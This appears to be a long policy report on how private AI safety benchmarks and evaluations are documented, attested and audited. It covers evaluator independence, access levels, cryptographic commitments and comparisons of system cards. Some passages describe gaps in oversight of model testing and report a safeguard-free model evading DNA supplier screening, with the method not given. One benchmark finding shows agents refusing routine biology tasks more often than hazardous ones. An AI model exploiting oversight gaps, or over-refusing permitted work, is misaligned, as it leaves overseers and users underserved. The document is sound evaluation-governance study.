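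| Re-marked a sample of answers | The marking is probably sound, depending on the size of the sample |
| Ran the same test again | The developer didn't invent the score or get it by luck |
| Ran a different test of the same ability | The conclusion doesn't depend on one set of questions |

The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments similarly distinguishes confirming a developer's claims from adding an independent method. Most attestations would only confirm claims. If the test was badly designed, a reviewer could rerun it perfectly and get the same misleading score.

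Sometimes the assurance comes from the developer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. They class such yes-or-no assurances as the minimal level of information about a company's own tests. The assurance has some value because a company takes a risk by putting a false statement on record, but an evaluator can't verify it without seeing the internal results.

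Even a reviewer who checks the answers can miss errors by checking too few. Suppose four errors in the invented test's key have lowered a model's score from 22 to 18. A reviewer who checks 30 of the 90 questions at random has a 19% chance of missing all four errors:

(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ÷ (90 × 89 × 88 × 87) = 0.19

The reviewer can do better by choosing the 30 questions from the 72 that the model supposedly got wrong, because errors of this kind can only be among those. The chance of missing all four then falls to 11%. Checking all 72 would be better for a test this short. For a longer test, the attestation should state how many questions the reviewer checked and how they were chosen.

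### Whether the reviewer is independent

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. An assessor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between AI companies and outside evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on.

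AEF-1 is meant to supply such rules, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it has serious loopholes. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

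In his invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and then assesses the company. During the assessment, his sister offers him a much better-paid job. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report isn't glowing.

Reviewers' interest in being invited back is the hardest problem to fix with disclosure. A reviewer can declare a fee or a former employer, but every reviewer who hopes to work in the field again has some interest in future access, and declaring that interest doesn't remove it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work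 on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One proposal, from Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, is for leading companies to pay into a common fund.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Evaluators would have full editorial control, and AI companies would not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings. The letter also calls for companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. That would help with the problem of future access, because another evaluator could contradict one who softened a finding.

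A review of a private test is easier to keep independent than an evaluation of a new model. The reviewer needs the questions and answer key, which the test's builders hold, and may not need anything from an AI company. The builders could therefore choose reviewers who have no stake in future access to models.

Few reviewers may be available, especially for biological tests. Five of STREAM's eight authors also helped write AEF-1, and two of those five were at SecureBio, which builds and runs such tests. This overlap brings expertise to both standards and isn't evidence of bias. But reviewers in such a small field will often know the people whose work they are checking, so an attestation should disclose past collaborations as well as financial ties.

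### Time and competence

Even a qualified, independent reviewer may do a superficial job if the developer allows only a few days. A reviewer with two days to read thousands of transcripts, for example, will probably confirm little more than that the transcripts exist. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. They note that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

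The reviewer also needs the right expertise for each claim. A microbiologist can tell whether the answer to a laboratory question is correct but may not know whether a different prompt would have doubled the model's score. An expert in prompting may be able to judge the prompt but not the answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia when no single organisation has all the skills needed. For a datasheet, two short attestations from suitable specialists would be better than one general statement from a famous institution.

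### Evaluator access under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most developed rules on outside access. Companies that sign it agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations but doesn't specify what kind of access is appropriate. They propose three levels of access, which they believe correspond to the standards named in the code.

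| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, including versions without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | The company's assertions about its results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, settings that control randomness, and the probabilities of each word | A detailed description of methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
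| AL3 | Also the model's internal workings and full access to its safety filters | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for leading companies, some of which have already offered parts of it. They found no case in which outside evaluators had tested a closed model with the third level of access. They based the levels on public information, so companies may be giving more access than they disclose. They also acknowledge that people can interpret the code differently.

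Deeper access to a model makes an outside evaluator's own tests more reliable, but it doesn't help much with checking a test that the developer has already run in private. For that, the reviewer needs the full reports and transcripts, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL3. A company can offer different levels of information and model access, so it could show a reviewer the transcripts while keeping the model's internal workings to itself. An attestation should therefore state the two levels separately.

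Long reviews also risk producing an attestation for a version that nobody can use, because developers may change a model significantly during the 20 days before release. The reviewers should therefore name the version they saw.

Regulators may get more access than private evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules that would entitle the European Commission to all the access a company gives its own employees, including to model weights and the systems that run the model. The institute argues that testing through an ordinary interface can't identify some systemic risks.

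### AI Assurance Levels

The access levels describe what an evaluator could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly comment on a particular system. AAL-2 requires them to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading AI developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They don't think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet.

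For a withheld test result, audit levels differ in whether the auditor has to trust that the transcripts are genuine. An auditor at AAL-1 may have to assume that the company handed over the real ones and didn't leave out a worse run. No audit available now fully protects readers against a company that cheats.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. An attestation about the invented benchmark could expire if the builders release version 2.0 or discover a leak, because the test would have changed since the reviewers gave their opinion.

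### Registering the threshold beforehand

Reviewers who arrive after the test can't easily tell whether the developer chose its threshold to fit the score. STREAM gives credit for saying whether the developer fixed its conditions in advance, but readers still have to trust the developer about when it did so. The developer can solve this by giving the threshold to an outside party before the first run and having that party confirm it afterwards.

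The builders of the invented benchmark could publish their rule-out threshold in the datasheet, but a developer could then adjust its model until it scored just below that threshold. If the builders think this is likely, they can instead register the threshold privately and publish it with the result.

If registration is private, a developer could register a novice-based threshold with one institute and an expert-based threshold with another, then cite whichever one the model met. The outside party should therefore keep a public list of registrations, showing the developer, the test and the date, even if the thresholds stay private. The list would also reveal planned tests whose results were never published.

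### Cryptographic commitments and hashmarks

The builders can also prove that they haven't changed a file without showing it to anyone in advance. The technique is a cryptographic commitment, and it works like a sealed envelope:

1. The builders put the final answer key, the pass rule and the version number in a file, along with a long random string that they keep secret.
2. They run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a code of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single answer produces a completely different one.
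3. They publish the code in the datasheet before testing and keep the file private.
4. After the test, they give the file to a reviewer, who runs it through the same function and compares the result with the published code.

If the codes match, the reviewer knows the answer key is the one the builders had when they published the code, because nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

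The secret random string in the file prevents guessing. An answer key for 90 four-option questions has about 10⁵⁴ possible versions, too many to try. Without the string, though, somebody who already knew 85 of the answers would have only 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations left, and could run each one through the hash function until the code matched.

Committing to each answer separately, with its own random string, lets the builders reveal one disputed answer later without exposing the rest.

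With hashmarks, which Paul Bricman proposed in 2023, the builders publish the questions and a hashed version of each correct answer. Anyone can then score a model by hashing its answers to the questions and counting the matches, without seeing the answer key. Outsiders can't do this scoring themselves when the key is sealed.

Outsiders can check answers against the published hashes only if they can hash an answer themselves, so the builders can't add a secret string. This also lets anyone test guesses, and an attacker would need at most four attempts to find the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options. Hashmarks therefore need answers that are hard to guess. The answers must also have only one accepted wording, because a model that answers "0.05 litres" when the key has "50 millilitres" gets no credit. Together, these requirements exclude most laboratory advice.

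The builders can slow an attacker down with a hash function that takes more computing time. Suppose there are a million plausible answers and each attempt takes one second. A single processor would need up to 12 days to try them all, but a thousand processors would need less than 17 minutes. A match would also confirm that an answer is correct, which could be valuable to an attacker if the test covers weapons.

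Hashmarks are therefore suitable only when the questions are safe to publish and the answers are hard to guess. Neither is true of the invented benchmark, so its builders should use a sealed commitment. The commitment proves only that the answer key hasn't changed since they sealed it. It doesn't show whether the answers are correct, or whether the questions are relevant to the threat or safe to share.

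### What laws and codes require

Companies must also follow legal disclosure rules, which are much less detailed than STREAM. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to requiring redaction notes. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

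They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but they don't have to send it to anyone when they publish, so this rule is more useful to a later investigator than to a reader.

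Companies that sign the EU code send a model report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, and publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material from the summary to keep safeguards effective or protect sensitive commercial information. They don't have to mark each removal, so a reader may not notice that something is missing. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet duties that have applied under the EU's AI Act since August 2025.

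The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep the records for five years after withdrawing the model. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A reviewer can't check an old result if nobody kept the prompts and answers, so test builders could still adopt the original rule voluntarily.

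The latest US commitments are voluntary too. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document that, according to NPR, includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The document lets the companies choose their own auditors, an arrangement that the Federation of American Scientists criticises.

### Whether safety becomes an excuse

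Critics can reasonably object that these rules give companies respectable reasons to hide bad news. A developer whose model did badly on a safeguard test could say that publishing the result would help attackers, and few outsiders could disprove this. The legal grounds for withholding make this easier because they include trade secrets as well as public safety. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

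They also argue, on the other side, that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and need expert judgement to interpret. Forcing companies to publish them could cause harm or mislead readers. Requiring companies to justify every redaction in public also has limits, because a precise justification can reveal the secret. For example, "We removed this because the model gave working instructions for one particular method" would already be an attention hazard. Companies might also respond to strict rules by running fewer tests or writing less down.

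The overall verdict of an evaluation is usually less dangerous to publish than the details behind it. A developer can say that its model exceeded a threshold, or that testers defeated its safeguards, without explaining how. If a developer withholds even the verdict, readers should suspect that it wants to avoid embarrassment, unless an outside party confirms that publishing the verdict would be hazardous, as it might be for a test of a single sensitive subject.

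The outside party can also compare the public and private versions and count the redactions by reason. It might report, for example, that 12 redactions protect the public, 5 protect trade secrets and 2 have no good justification. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version of an audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, who could then ask about the two unjustified redactions. This check works without showing the public the hazardous material, but only if the company can neither choose the outside party nor edit its count.

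## How published documentation measures up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compares three model reports with STREAM, a standard that sets out what readers need to know about chemical and biological test results. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and include results from private tests. All three came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM was published in August, so none of the companies was trying to meet it.

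### The STREAM comparison

The three researchers chose one report per company. They considered only public reports on frontier models from companies that had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or had written too little about these tests for a useful comparison. The results therefore describe some of the most detailed reporting of the time.

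For most tests, two of the three researchers separately graded every criterion that applied and noted the passages they relied on. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Before finalising their judgements, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. Because they were short of time, only one researcher did the initial grading of the Gemini report, though all three discussed it.

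The assessment used 23 criteria instead of STREAM's 28, apparently because it counted alternatives, such as the rules for human graders and those for automated graders, as a single criterion. Of the 23, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were met only partly, and 7 were not met by any report, even partly.

Those totals combine the best answer to each criterion from any test in any report, and no single test did as well. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

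The companies also left out different details. All three ran a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Each company could have improved its report by including what the others disclosed. In some cases, it only needed to repeat a figure from the benchmark's original paper, such as the number of questions.

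No report met the criteria for including an example question, giving full details of elicitation, or stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies either hadn't thought of these or had practical reasons for leaving them out. For example, elicitation details might help attackers or competitors.

A company can explain what would have changed its conclusion without revealing any test questions, so secrecy is a weaker excuse for omitting this. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither told readers which combination of results would have led to a higher risk level. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, so they ask for an indicative set of conditions that the company can revise later.

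### What readers missed in three cases

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Readers could see that it did somewhat better than its predecessors on every test, but not whether any of the scores were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

One of those six comparisons is unfair to the experts, because on the virology test they had to identify every correct statement, while Gemini only had to pick one answer. A datasheet can prevent this kind of mismatch by giving each format a fixed name and its own baseline.

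The virology test's format also caused a problem in OpenAI's report. OpenAI used the easier multiple-choice format, in which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format could probably no longer distinguish between strong models.

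OpenAI named the format it used. It couldn't have known that this format departed from SecureBio's recommended method, which hadn't been published yet, but it could have warned readers that the format might hide differences between the models. OpenAI did clearly explain its changes to ProtocolQA in the same report.

The third case is a private test of 33 questions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described it as covering biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Readers couldn't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a good answer was a short summary or detailed instructions. One redacted question, like those OpenAI published in 2024, would have made this much clearer with little risk of contamination.

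The Gemini and o3 cases are stronger evidence than the Opus 4 case that documentation matters, because in both, figures from outside the report changed how a reader would interpret the result. For Opus 4, an example question might have made the test look either more or less relevant to the threat.

### Limits of the comparison

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies by their own criteria for good reporting. The companies' review could correct factual mistakes, but it couldn't show that these criteria were the right ones. The main text also doesn't give how often the two graders agreed, which STREAM requires from developers who use human graders. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

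The comparison covers only benchmarks, so Anthropic got no credit, for example, for its controlled trial of AI help with planning bioweapons. The totals give every criterion the same weight, although a missing human baseline usually matters more to a reader than a missing forecast of future performance. Three reports from one season also can't represent the whole industry.

### A survey of public results

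Reuel and colleagues looked at far more results in much less depth. In June 2026, they used their Evaluation Cards tool to survey 101,843 public results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked which fields contained any information but didn't judge its quality.

The main finding is that outsiders could rerun almost none of these tests as reported. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The setting that controls randomness was missing for 93.9%, and the limit on answer length for 95.6%. For tests of AI agents, the plan and the limits on the agent's run were always missing.

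Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both had reported on the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers disclosed none. Evaluators can publish these settings without revealing any test questions, so the need to keep questions private doesn't explain the omissions.

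The benchmarks themselves also had little documentation. The median benchmark had information for 3 of the 28 fields that the tool checks, or 10.7%. Scores were always present, but background information was usually missing.

That figure may be too pessimistic, because the tool had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no match, even if its builders had published a description somewhere. The survey is better evidence of how hard the information is to find than of how much exists.

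Few results had independent confirmation, because for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs only one party had reported results. In 181 groups, several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for chance variation, so some of these differences may mean little.

Developers were the only source for just 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents. But Reuel and colleagues collected results mainly from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions. They may have missed tests that a company reports only in its own system card, where many private weapons tests appear.

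### System cards from 2026

The author alone assessed the newer documents discussed below. No second grader checked the results, and the organisations concerned did not review them, so these assessments deserve less weight than the STREAM comparison. They focus on the threat model, the baseline and the handling constraints.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists seven chemical and biological tests that the company ran itself. Three also appeared in the o3 report: a virology troubleshooting test, the open-ended ProtocolQA, and a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. This overlap helps readers follow progress over time. Another test measures improvement over GPT-5.4, which leaves the same gap as in the Gemini report unless readers also get an absolute comparison. The card describes outside tests by SecureBio and CAISI in separate sections, so readers can distinguish them from OpenAI's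 own.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it treats all three models in the family as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. It could publish this verdict without revealing any test material.

In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT but kept the July versions in its Codex and Work products. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month in its updated card, but a score report that names only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either version.

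The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, from another developer, comes closer to describing how private tests must be handled, because it groups them by how hazardous they are. But it still omits who holds the questions and whether a developer may train on them.

### SecureBio's independent reports

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It reports these dates, the reasoning setting for its knowledge tests, and the refusal rate on each test. It also discloses that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Three experts with doctorates spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand, and SecureBio describes their fields and experience.

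**Threat model.** SecureBio discusses attackers mainly in its findings and conclusions. It thinks the model's refusals probably limit how much it helps novices, but considers help with experts' sophisticated planning a critical concern. It doesn't describe an attacker's resources, and the main text gives no threshold below which a capability would have been ruled out. The model scored high, but without this information a low score would have been hard to interpret.

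SecureBio uses human experts as the baseline and reports that the model outperformed all of them on each of the four knowledge tests. In a figure caption for one test, SecureBio mentions an exception, an expert who had answered only two questions. Experts often answered only some of the questions. The main text doesn't cover how SecureBio recruited or paid the experts, or how much time they had.

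This baseline is also becoming less useful. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier OpenAI models beat every expert on some or all of these tests too. Readers can no longer tell these models apart by comparing them with the experts, so they have to rely on the raw scores.

The raw scores look more precise than they are. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 52.0% ± 0.3%, a margin so small that it probably reflects only differences between repeated runs. The test has only 322 questions, so the 95% margin for similar questions outside the test could be as large as ±5 percentage points.

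SecureBio covers most handling constraints in its published principles, which apply to all its assessments. This saves repetition, but readers of a single report may not know the principles exist. A link to them beside each private test would solve the problem.

SecureBio is candid about what it couldn't establish. It didn't systematically test whether people could jailbreak GPT-5.5, so it doesn't claim that the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 on BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals. SecureBio draws no clear conclusion from the difference because OpenAI had switched off the filters for GPT-5.5 but not for GPT-5.4.

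OpenAI gave SecureBio deeper access than before for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, switching off the filters and also providing a version of the model that hadn't learned to refuse requests. Testing both versions mattered because, on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers use, the version with safeguards refused outright, while the other set a new record.

SecureBio published this finding without naming the method the model used, and explained that the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. This discloses more than the Frontier Model Forum's cautious default would suggest, because it draws attention to a particular capability. The disclosure also gives suppliers a reason to check their screening systems, and SecureBio could tell them the method privately.

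A discrepancy between the two reports shows why readers need exact model versions. In the first report, SecureBio scores GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on its World Class Biology test. In its summary of the second, it says GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for the older model. Refusals could account for part of the gap, since excluding the 4.9% of questions that GPT-5.5 refused would raise its score to about 56%. The rest might come from a difference between the pre-release and released versions, but SecureBio doesn't explain the gap in its summary.

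METR (2026) also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release and lists what OpenAI gave it, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. Near the top of its post, METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Readers can't tell whether the review changed anything, but they know OpenAI could have blocked the post. SecureBio's rules, by contrast, don't let developers redact poor results.

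### The BioSecBench-Refusal paper

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a partly public test of whether AI agents refuse the right biological tasks. It has 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks that hide a hazard. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. These combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and most refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

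The paper describes the tasks well. Fourteen experts wrote and reviewed them, and the paper breaks them down by type of threat, biosafety level, research topic and kind of data. But it doesn't specify a particular attacker. Some red-team tasks simulate incompetence and others abuse, and these call for different safeguards, because a warning might be enough for a careless researcher but wouldn't stop someone with bad intentions.

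Wintermute and colleagues give no human baseline either, only comparisons between models and between the two sets of tasks. They argue that no single refusal rate is correct, because the right balance depends on who is using the model. That is reasonable for the routine tasks, but readers would learn a lot from knowing how many of the 46 hidden hazards a trained biosafety officer would spot.

The example tasks are the best part of the disclosure. Wintermute and colleagues published the wording of one task from each set. The hazard in the red-team example is in an attached data file, so readers can see what kind of task the model faces without getting the dangerous part. Builders of other tests could do the same when the hazard is in a separate file.

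Published documentation gives much less detail for the handling field. Wintermute and colleagues keep the full set under "restricted access", which they say is accepted practice in biosecurity research. They don't explain who can apply, who decides, or whether developers may train on the tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a launch post from one of the two companies behind the test, directs readers to interactive records of the models' runs. Such records can contain the text of a task, so a datasheet should state which tasks they cover.

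Two scoring details also affect how to interpret the refusal rates. A language model judged whether each agent had refused a task, but the paper doesn't name that model or compare its judgements with a person's. Of 5,136 runs, 509 produced nothing the team could score. The team counted these as not blocked, so the true refusal rates could be higher than published.

### MLCommons and its 2024 datasheet

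The MLCommons benchmark is the only one of these tests that came with a document called a datasheet. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presented 43,090 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, hate, self-harm and weapons. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, called this version a trial and warned against using it to assess real systems.

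The datasheet follows the form that Gebru and colleagues designed for ordinary datasets. Readers can learn who made and paid for the prompts, how the team wrote them, and that nobody should train on them. Some answers are incomplete. The answer about how the people involved were paid mentions 12 outside experts but no payment. The datasheet gives only the range of category sizes, from 1,810 to 27,250 prompts. The largest category, hate, makes up 63% of the total, so it would dominate a simple average.

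The datasheet in Vidgen and colleagues' paper has no field for a threat model or a baseline. They describe the attacker elsewhere in the paper, more clearly than many later documents do. They imagine a malicious adult who knows little about how to cause harm, asks basic questions and doesn't use jailbreaks. A good score therefore provides no evidence about how a model responds to a skilled attacker. This description belongs in the datasheet, where someone who reads nothing else would find it.

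Vidgen and colleagues published all the prompts but withheld the models' answers, because some might help people cause harm or get past safety filters. They left specialised terms out of the prompts to make them safe to publish, and they acknowledge that this made the test less effective. They also did not name the models they tested, because the benchmark was only a trial.

The paper also includes detailed handling rules, with penalties that are not in the datasheet. Developers who publish results must not train on the prompts, and must retract their scores if they find the prompts in their training data. They must give the test's version number and label results from old versions as obsolete. MLCommons can publicly correct false claims and ban a system from the benchmark.

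The next version was much less open, as Vidgen and colleagues had predicted. According to *AILuminate* (2025), version 1.0 has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones. MLCommons published 1,200 of the practice prompts, which is 5% of all 24,000, and provides the other practice prompts on request. It keeps the official set confidential so that developers can't tailor their models to it, and holds further prompts in reserve to replace official ones.

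The table summarises three of these documents.

| Document | Threat model | Baseline | Handling constraints | Withheld material and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report | Novice and expert attackers, without their resources | Experts and other models | Mostly in separate principles | Test questions and parts of quoted answers, to avoid misuse or leaks |
| BioSecBench-Refusal paper | Types of hazard, but no particular attacker | Other models only | "Restricted access", without terms | 105 of 107 tasks, citing accepted biosecurity practice |
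| MLCommons datasheet (2024) | Hazard categories; attacker described elsewhere in the paper | None | Open licence and a warning against training; penalties elsewhere in the paper | No prompts; models' answers withheld to prevent harm |

### Whether reporting has improved

Reporting has probably improved in some ways since spring 2025. SecureBio's 2026 reports contain details of access, refusals and safeguards that help readers interpret the scores. Wintermute and colleagues published example tasks, which none of the three model reports in the STREAM comparison did. In 2025, Reed and colleagues also had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

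These examples don't establish a trend, though. Reed and colleagues graded developers' reports on their own models, while outside evaluators and test builders wrote most of the detailed documents from 2026. An evaluator whose reputation depends on its methods has more reason to describe them than a company launching a product. A fair comparison would apply the same 23 criteria to the same three companies' latest system cards, preferably with graders who had no part in writing STREAM.

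The weakest fields have changed less. Handling constraints are still scattered or missing, and SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report has no advance statement of what would have changed its conclusion. The Evaluation Cards survey found large gaps in the reporting of basic settings as late as June 2026. Any progress among leading developers and specialist evaluators therefore hasn't reached most public results.

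### Whether better documentation leads to better decisions

The case for datasheets depends on the assumption that people who know more about a test will make better decisions about the model. Neither the STREAM comparison nor the Evaluation Cards survey tested this assumption, because both measured what documents contain rather than how readers used them.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who were generally positive about the cards. One said the time saved was "huge". But a reader can save time and still reach the wrong conclusion, and people who agree to discuss a new tool may be unusually interested in it. Reuel and colleagues plan a more systematic study of how people use the cards.

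The Gemini and o3 cases provide indirect evidence. A regulator who saw the expert scores would probably have worried more about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one who saw the results of the harder virology test would have known that o3 improved on o1. It is unclear whether either company would have released its model differently, since its own staff may already have known those results.

Researchers could test whether datasheets help regulators interpret scores. They could give one group of regulators only a score and another group the same score with a datasheet, then ask both whether the model needs stronger safeguards. They would compare both groups' answers with those of specialists who had seen the private questions. The study should include some badly designed tests, because a polished datasheet might make readers trust a poor test more than they should.
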